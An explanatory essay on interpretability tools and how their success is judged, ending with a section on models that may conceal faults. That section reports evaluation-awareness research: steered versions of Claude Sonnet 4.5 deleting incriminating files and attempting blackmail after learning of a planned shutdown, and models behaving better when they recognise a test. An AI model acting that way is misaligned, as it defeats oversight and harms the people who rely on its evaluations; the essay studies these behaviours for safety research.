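# Interpretability for AI Safety: Whether It Is a Distinct Aim and How Its Success Is Judged

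## What is interpretability, and what tools does it use?

Interpretability is the study of why an AI model behaves as it does, often by examining its internal workings. It is needed because developers design a modern model's training procedure but don't specify what the model learns from a very large body of text during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Researchers were already asking in the 1980s what neural networks had learned. Much recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and AI safety motivates a good deal of it.

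Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications. An applicant whom the model turned down wants to know why. The applicant needs a user-facing explanation, an account of a model's output for someone who uses the model or whom its decisions affect. An engineer who has noticed that the model misreads incomes in foreign currencies wants to find the cause and fix it, which is debugging. An evaluator, who must decide whether the bank can trust the model with more responsibility, wants to know whether it has a goal that it does not disclose. This is safety-oriented interpretability, which aims to find or rule out dangerous properties of a model, such as deception or hidden objectives.

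They can all use the same tools on the same model, but it is less clear whether they can share a standard of success. The engineer knows what the fault looks like and can check that it has gone. The evaluator may be searching for something that does not exist or that the model conceals, and could find nothing in either case. Whether safety-oriented interpretability needs its own standards of success depends in part on what kind of claim each tool can support.

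### From text to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the list after layer $\ell$ is

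$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the list after the attention step. After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, and starts again with the longer text.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record it exactly. The numbers are hard to interpret because single positions in the list (neurons) often respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, so concepts have to share them.

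Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for concepts such as Texas or the colour red. Most tools rely on the assumption that each pattern is a direction, roughly a fixed set of proportions among the numbers, and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples. They also treat superposition as a hypothesis about large language models that nobody has yet established.

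### Black-box and white-box methods

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods read or change its internals.

The black-box approach can uncover even factors that sway a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used it to find such factors in loan decisions. A language model read 30 loan applications and proposed concepts that might affect the decisions. For each concept, a program produced two versions of an application, one that promoted the concept and one that removed or reduced it, and collected the tested model's decisions. A statistical test compared how often the decision flipped in each direction, and another model checked whether the written reasoning had cited the concept.

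In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other, although they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its written reasoning, the model called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in the rejection and acceptable in the approval, and never mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

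This is causal evidence, and a rejected applicant would learn more from it than from the model's own reasoning. But it shows only that the input affects the decision, not how the sentence has its effect inside the model, and it covers only the concepts that a person or model thought to propose. Barez and colleagues add that two models with identical outputs on a test can compute them in different ways, one of which may break down on unfamiliar inputs. White-box methods can in principle distinguish such models, but they take more labour and require access to activations, which outside users of a commercial model often lack.

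### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. The researcher trains it on labeled activations, such as those from statements marked true or false, and it can then score new activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constant learned in training, and $g$ turns the weighted sum into a prediction.

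High accuracy is evidence only that the property can be decoded from the activation. Even that needs testing, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues describe a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which the researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the first. A score of 95% on the real labels would show very little if the second probe scored 90% on the random ones. Low accuracy does not rule out that the model holds the information, because the information may be in a form that this kind of probe cannot detect.

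### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the property that its labels mark, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of features and represents each activation as a short list of them, with a strength for each.

An autoencoder in general is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a restricted code. Here the restriction is that most entries in the code must be zero. In the standard version, training minimises

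$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \mathrm{Dec}(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\,\right], \qquad z = \mathrm{Enc}(h).$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into the code $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from it. The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the total strength of the active features, with a weight set by $\lambda$, which pushes most features to zero.

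The features are named afterwards, when a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate each one most strongly and works out what they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper, describes a feature that responds mostly to apostrophes and reports which next tokens became less likely when the feature was deleted. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an account of work that Anthropic first published in 2024, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and again found interpretable features.

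A sparse autoencoder shows that certain directions, called features, recur in the activations and respond to certain texts. Labeling these features is an extra step. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the loss would be just as low if no human could understand any of the features. They also note that a label can describe something merely correlated with a feature's real role, and then fail on new data.

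### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researcher chooses a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, replaces the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and reads the model's output. The direction may come from the weights of a probe or from a sparse autoencoder. Another popular method, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with refusals, is to average the activations over requests that the model refuses and subtract the average over matched requests that it answers. Moving the activations along this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses.

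Steering can show that an activation influences a behaviour, a causal claim that neither a probe score nor a list of features supports by itself. It does not fully explain how the model produces the behaviour, because an intervention can alter several features at once or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. A direction that works on one task may also fail on another.

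### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one describing an activation in words and the other rebuilding the activation from the words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Both members of the pair start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short passages, $z$. The reconstructor reads only those passages and outputs its estimate of the activation, $AR(z)$. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

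$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2\,\right].$$

Here $AV(\cdot \mid h)$ is the verbalizer's distribution over descriptions of $h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

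$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A system that ignored its input and always returned the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which typically brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. After the main training, their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

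This loss does not require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not even require the text to be readable by a human, or its meaning to have any connection with the activation. The summaries used at the start, and a penalty for drifting from their style, keep the descriptions in readable English, but the descriptions still contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat through training, while reconstruction kept improving.

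Šekrst and Geld explain how a description can score well on reconstruction even if part of it is false. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right region, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result from a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the loop was working, and linear probes classified the same activations better than the system did.

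There is some evidence that the reconstruction score depends partly on whether the claims are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one. The effect was noisy, though, and the claims were all about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it, which is what an evaluator cares about most. Newer versions try to reduce false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the verbalizer against a distribution of activations that would fit the description, which limits the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also cut the number of false claims, but they found that long training can lower performance on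 some auditing tests. For now, it is safest to follow Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' recommendation to read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm any hypothesis by other means.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can show that a model's activations carry some information, but not that the information affects the model's decisions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical methods, describes this limit as "Decodability is not causality". When the loan model processes a sentence about religion, its activations will very probably carry that information, and a probe could detect it. The probe might work just as well on a model whose decisions did not depend on religion.

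To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change the information and watch the behaviour. One technique, amnesic probing, takes the direction $w$ that a probe has learned and removes that component from the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

If deleting the information changes the model's answers, that is evidence the model was using it, provided the deletion did not damage anything else. If the answers stay the same, the test is inconclusive, because the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

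Replacing information can test an explanation better than deleting it. Šekrst and Geld use a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as their benchmark. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 activated a feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested the explanation because the model could have given a different answer. (The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, so some doubt remains about exactly what the researchers changed.) Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a verbal description in a similar way. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, then steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The steering worked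 about half the time.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the information a probe can read from a model differs from the information the model uses. The researchers applied an existing truth probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Deleting 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, shared features flipped 12% of answers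 and probe-only features 8.5%, so shared features still had the larger effect, but the original figures overstate the difference. The deletions mostly changed "True" to "False", whichever was correct, so they did not make the model honest.

This kind of test is needed only for some purposes. The applicant's complaint requires it, because evidence that the model registered religion would not show that religion affected the decision. But Barez and colleagues accept a probe as a detector of hidden bad behaviour even where nobody has shown that the model uses the information the probe reads, since the detector only has to flag the danger.

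## How is success judged when the aim is to explain a decision or fix a fault?

People who ask for an interpretable model may want different things from it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorted the motives in the research literature into five groups. Some researchers wanted grounds for trusting a model, and some hoped the associations it had learned would suggest causes in the real world. Others wanted to know whether it would still work when conditions changed, to get more useful information from it than a prediction alone, or to check that its decisions were fair and ethical.

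These aims can conflict. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The records supported this, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. An explanation that increased doctors' trust in the model would have endangered patients. Lipton concludes that "interpretability" does not name a single concept, and that anyone who explains a model's decisions should state the purpose of the explanation and show that it achieves that purpose.

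All these motives arise because accuracy on test data does not capture everything people care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the demand for explanations to "incompleteness", meaning that nobody has written down some part of the goal in a form that a computer could optimise or check. A bank may want to lend fairly but be unable to list every way lending can be unfair. Safety is another of their cases, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. They see no need for explanation where errors have no serious consequences, or where long use has shown that a system works, as with sorting mail by postal code.

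### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to test an explanation. The most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, uses the real task and the people who do it. For example, a researcher might ask two groups of lawyers to check a bank's refusals for discrimination, give only one group the explanations, and compare how many cases each group finds. Doshi-Velez and Kim also consider explanations written by humans an important baseline.

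Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Both tasks measure people's understanding of the model, whether or not the model is right.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher measures a formal proxy for a good explanation, such as how few variables it uses, without testing the explanation on people. This is easier than running a study with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation. Two such proxies are a sparse autoencoder's training loss and the share of variance that a natural language autoencoder explains. Even a very good result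 on either would not show that an engineer could use the tool to find a fault.

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) cites evidence that tests of explanations with domain experts, real models and real tasks can give very different results from simplified versions of those tests.

### What a good explanation does for its recipient

The recipient of an explanation should understand it, but asking people whether they understand is a poor test. Sokol and Vogt report that people's own ratings can contradict their measured performance, because an explanation can leave people wrongly believing that they understand a system. Asking people to predict the model's outputs or spot its errors is a safer test.

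People can also understand an explanation and still be misled by it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application, it cited the debt ratio, a reason that was easy to follow but left out the effect of religion. Lipton warned in 2016 that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones. He compared these to admissions officials' appeals to "leadership" that disguise discrimination.

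The explanation must also answer the question the person asked. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether race or sex unduly affects a hiring model, and a developer who wants to remove the inputs the model doesn't use. A list of inputs ranked by importance might satisfy the developer, but it would not settle the regulator's question because it does not show what the model uses each input for. A rejected loan applicant usually wants something narrower than either. Jessica Newman suggests in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that for a credit score, naming the factors that lowered the person's score, such as a late payment, might be enough.

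Some recipients have to decide whether to follow the model. A loan officer who treats its output as advice should accept the advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Suppose the decision is yes or no, the advice is right with probability $p$, and the officer follows right advice at rate $r$ and wrong advice at rate $w$. The officer's accuracy is then

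$$A = p\,r + (1-p)(1-w).$$

An explanation helps the officer tell good advice from bad only if it widens the gap between $r$ and $w$. If it raises both by the same amount, accuracy still improves whenever the advice is right more than half the time. For example, if the advice is 80% accurate, following both right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by 3 percentage points. A small gain in accuracy may therefore mean only that people follow the advice more often.

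Recent experiments suggest that explanations often fail to help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, but the paper warns against concluding that they had become better at distinguishing it from incorrect advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the AI's answer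 and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had risen. They would have done far better by always following the AI, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time.

However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. It also cites earlier work in which explanations improved reliance when they revealed where the AI might fail. An explanation's usefulness may depend on whether the recipient can check it against something. A loan officer can compare "monthly income of $2,000" with a payslip, but has little to check "weak financial profile" against.

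### Contesting a decision, and what the law requires

The applicant may also want to challenge the decision. Lipton argues that this requires an explanation made up of falsifiable claims, and a way for the applicant to dispute those claims and get the decision changed if they are wrong. The second condition depends on the bank's procedures, so improving the explanation cannot satisfy it.

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). A person can ask whoever used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health,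 safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention a model's internal workings, and a bank, for example, could plausibly comply without examining them.

Article 86 gives a right to explanation only where EU law does not already provide one. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, therefore comes first and that the AI Act only fills gaps. The timing is also unsettled. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the uses that lawmakers postponed to that date. But Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements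 for high-risk systems, so it is less clear when a rejected applicant can rely on it.

### What a good explanation does for an engineer

An engineer debugging a model needs to find the cause of the fault and fix it without damaging anything else. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, describe someone who wants the model to work in all or almost all cases, and for every subset of the data. This person has technical training, so an explanation can be complicated as long as it is faithful to the model and they can act on it.

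Even a faithful explanation can point to the wrong cause. Many popular methods, including two called SHAP and LIME, score each input by its importance to the output. Haufe and colleagues show how such scores can mislead, using a model with two inputs. Let $Y$ be the quantity to predict, let $X_2$ be noise that is independent of $Y$, and let

$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

The best linear model adds the two inputs, since $X_1 + X_2 = Y$. It gives $X_2$ as much weight as $X_1$, although $X_2$ alone carries no information about $Y$. The model uses $X_2$ to cancel the noise in $X_1$.

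The same thing could happen at a bank. Suppose applicants report last month's income, which varies with the season, and the model uses the month of application to correct for this. An engineer who sees a high score for the month might think the pattern is spurious and delete the month, which would make the model worse. A common test of explanations removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and checks whether performance drops. Performance would drop here, so the explanation would pass the test without exposing the engineer's mistake.

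In other cases a high score does reveal a fault. Haufe and colleagues cite a study in which such methods helped identify an image classifier's reliance on a watermark that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. An engineer cannot distinguish the watermark from the month by the score alone, and has to know how the data arose. So even when a model clearly uses some information, that use may or may not be a fault.

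The engineer can test a repair more directly by running the model on examples of the fault not used to find it, and then on all its other tasks. The second test matters because interventions on a model's internals often affect more than their target. For example, the deletions that Tiwari and colleagues made in a deceptive model mostly pushed its answers towards "False", and an engineer who tested only false statements could have mistaken this for a repair.

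None of this requires an experiment with lay users. Biecek and Samek object to reviewers who demand user studies for tools that only developers will see. They would judge a method by whether it brings a measurable benefit, which may be completely different for a lay user and a developer.

### One loan and two explanations

Suppose an applicant earns 2,000 Kuwaiti dinars a month, worth about $6,000, and pays $1,000 a month on existing debts. The bank's model ignores the currency and treats her income as $2,000. It calculates that debt payments take up half her income, when the true share is about a sixth, and rejects her.

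The bank writes to her that it refused the loan because debts take up 50% of her monthly income of $2,000, and its limit is 40%. She can understand this, and it answers her question. She can also prove it wrong with a payslip, and a loan officer who reads it can override the model. The bank can confirm that the income figure made the difference by resubmitting the application with her income in dollars. If the bank then reconsiders her case, the explanation has done everything she needed. But it fails as debugging, because the engineer still does not know why the model ignores the currency, and the bank will misread the next application from someone who earns dinars.

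The engineer compares activations from matched applications and finds that information about the currency reaches the income figure when the currency is euros or pounds, but not when it is dinars. Copying the missing information from a matched application corrects the decision. After she trains the model on more examples with less common currencies, the errors disappear from a fresh set of applications, and decisions on all other applications stay as accurate as before. This explanation passes every test for debugging, but the applicant could not check a claim about activations or learn from it which figure in her file to dispute.

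Some explanations help a loan applicant because they expose a weakness in the model. Lipton notes that people can improve the debt ratio used in their credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same. A rejected applicant could understand this advice, follow it and get the loan, yet be no more likely to repay it. For the engineer, the same explanation is evidence that applicants can manipulate the model.

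### How often researchers test explanations with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in a large database. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method with humans.

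The true share is probably higher, because a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues calculate that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. The papers they counted must also include some on tools for developers, which may not need such tests. So the 0.7% figure is a poor guide to how many researchers skip a test they should run, but both reviews suggest that most papers contain no evidence from people.

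Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some tested only two or three domain experts. Many asked participants whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Such tests measure whether people like an explanation, but the experiments on reliance show that this is a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions.

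Companies also seem to have used explanations mainly for debugging. Newman describes a 2020 study that included about 30 interviews and covered 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most used them internally, to help engineers run sanity checks and find spurious correlations. The organisations said explanations for end users were harder to provide, partly because of privacy risks and partly because it was unclear to them what these explanations should achieve.

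### Whether these aims need interpretability

If people want explanations for the sake of fairness or safety, it may be better to pursue those goals directly, using whatever tools achieve them. Maya Krishnan argues this in *Against Interpretability*, which Andrea Pederferri summarises in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Krishnan holds that the concept of interpretability is unclear and hard to implement, and that people mostly value it as a means to other ends.

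The loan example gives this argument some support, because Arcuschin and colleagues found the influence of religion without looking inside the model. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that researchers mostly demonstrate fairness with statistics, and that knowing exactly how a model handles its inputs is not enough to certify it as fair. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) says that explanations often do little to help people with the goals behind them, such as challenging a decision. It describes recourse, the ability to correct wrong data and learn how to get a different result, as closer to what people need.

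But Krishnan's advice works best when someone can measure the underlying goal. A bank can measure how often it approves applicants of each religion once it has thought to check for religious bias. Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompleteness is that the bank may not have thought of every kind of bias, and an explanation might reveal one that nobody had defined in advance. The same reasoning applies more strongly to safety, where tests may not have triggered the failure that matters.

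This reply shows only that direct measurement can fall short, not that interpretability does better. For safety uses, Krishnan's argument suggests a demanding comparison: an evaluator with access to the model's internals should find problems that an equally capable evaluator would miss with the same time but only the model's outputs.

### Explanations for users and explanations for developers

Biecek and Samek think explanation research has suffered from confusing two cultures, BLUE and RED. BLUE work, named from letters in "responsible", "legal", "trust" and "ethics", is about human values. Its typical audience is a bank customer or patient who has received a decision, and its explanations should be simple. RED work, named for "research", "explore" and "debug", is about validating models for the experts who train, audit or repair them. The names also refer to computer security, where a blue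 team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find weaknesses.

Safety-oriented interpretability is mostly RED in its audience and methods. An evaluator looking for a hidden objective needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, even if it is hard to read. Biecek and Samek also want RED researchers to look for "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody has anticipated. When they discuss large language models, however, they divide safety between the two cultures. They associate BLUE with benchmarks for whether a model is truthful, ethical and "aligned", and RED with understanding a model in order to control it. Examining activations to find out whether a model is lying therefore belongs to both cultures, because it uses a RED method to assess truthfulness, which they associate with BLUE.

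Biecek and Samek admit that some uses will not fit their two categories, but defend having only two because they are easy to remember. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, use four: developers who improve a model, operators who base decisions on its outputs, the people those decisions affect, and validators such as auditors and compliance officers. Biecek and Samek include auditing in RED, but an auditor, unlike an engineer, may never repair the model and has to give a verdict that regulators, customers or the public can rely on.

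That verdict may be that the model has no serious fault. Biecek and Samek say that no fixed catalogue of explanations is enough for an in-depth analysis, and that exploring a model will always take imagination. This is reasonable advice for an engineer, who makes progress with every fault found and can stop when the model works well enough. But an auditor who finds no faults still has to decide whether the search was thorough enough to call the model safe, and neither the BLUE nor the RED standard includes a way to decide that.

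## What changes when the model may be concealing something?

If a model can conceal its faults, an auditor may find none even after a thorough search. Barez and colleagues argue that behaviour-based safety measures, such as attacking a model to expose its weaknesses, are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing while having other aims. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes the same danger, in which a model becomes misaligned, deceives evaluators so that they miss the problem, and does harm once it is in use.

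The argument that safety-oriented interpretability needs its own standards of success rests on six claims:

1. The model may behave differently when someone examines it.
2. The model's own account of itself is not evidence.
3. Evaluators often want a negative or universal claim, such as "nothing here is dangerous".
4. The cases they are looking for are rare.
5. A method must keep working on later models, and under training that could wear it out.
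6. No one can observe the true answer.

People who explain decisions or fix faults may already face some of these problems. If they could deal with a problem by applying their usual standards more strictly, their work differs from safety work only in degree. The difference is one of kind if a method could fully meet those standards without addressing the problem.

### Behaviour under examination

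Programmers call a fault a "heisenbug" if it disappears when they try to observe it, often because the debugging tool changes the program's timing. This happens by accident, and a less intrusive tool will usually reveal the fault. The pollution from Volkswagen's diesel cars was harder to discover because the company programmed them to detect an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. An inspector who repeated the official test would have kept getting clean results.

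A model that recognises tests is a harder problem than Volkswagen's software, because nobody wrote the part that recognises them. Inspectors therefore have no programmer to question and no line of code to look for. Engineers accept a repair if the model passes on new examples and on all its other tasks, but this model could pass all those tests only because it recognises that it is being tested. If models really do behave this way, the problem is different in kind from debugging.

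### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The company ran the model through 100 invented scenarios, each of which tempted it to do something wrong. In one, the model played an AI assistant that had been leaking a company's techniques to students. Emails in the scenario showed that a compliance scan was coming, and that a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the incriminating files without leaving a record.

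According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model took a misaligned action in none of the 100 scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also said in more than 80% of cases that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

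Anthropic first looked for what changed inside the model during the later stages of training. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. The features that strengthened most on tests of misalignment included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. The features barely changed on ordinary documents.

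The researchers then used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being in a test. They chose 14 directions: ten sparse autoencoder features, and four differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They reran the scenarios, steering against one direction at a time at every token. In every case the model mentioned tests less often. With some directions it also began to misbehave, in 8–9% of scenarios at most, though for most directions the rate was between 1% and 5%, or zero. In the scenario about leaked techniques, the unsteered model had refused to destroy evidence, but with one direction suppressed it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

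Steering can also damage a model, which might then misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that strong steering made another model, Qwen3-32B, return empty responses in some settings. To test for such damage, Anthropic steered against ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. Awareness fell less than it had with the chosen features, and the model took no misaligned actions. This makes general damage a poor explanation, though not an impossible one. The steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic says this is unusual, and it may mean that steering had somewhat impaired the model's reasoning. Some directions may also have mixed awareness of tests with ethical restraint. Anthropic thinks this less likely, because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour.

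The figure of roughly 8% is also the largest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent. It shows how far steering could move the result and is not an estimate of how often an unsuspecting model would misbehave.

The effect also varied from test to test. On 50 scenarios that invited the model to sabotage research, suppression raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few, while Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. On scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero throughout. To check whether the features mattered without steering, Anthropic sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that did not mention a test. Among these, features linked to awareness predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly.

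Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained only part of the model's improvement over its predecessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, partly because the model had also improved in tests it could not tell apart from ordinary use.

An evaluator has the same problem whether the model is scheming or just behaving better because it recognises a test, since in both cases the test result is better than the conduct it is meant to predict. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test made its ethical principles more salient. When steering did lead to misconduct, the model mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with a leading scenario, and did not pursue goals of its own.

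### The July 2026 experiment

In July 2026, Anthropic published a similar experiment on the same model, using a different way to find the directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in the activations for each token in a model's vocabulary. Strengthening the direction for "fake" makes the model more likely to write "fake" at some point, now or later. To find these directions, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ changes the activations at the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

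$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix the model uses to score next tokens gives one direction per token. The averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model say across many contexts, beyond what the model happens to say in one.

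The researchers applied the lens to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

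They then removed the directions for about 30 such tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", from the layers where the lens gives meaningful readings. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, both with and without the removal. The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

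In most of the altered runs, the model still declined to blackmail, but because blackmail was wrong rather than because it suspected a test. As in 2025, awareness of the test explains part of the model's good behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the result concerning for that reason.

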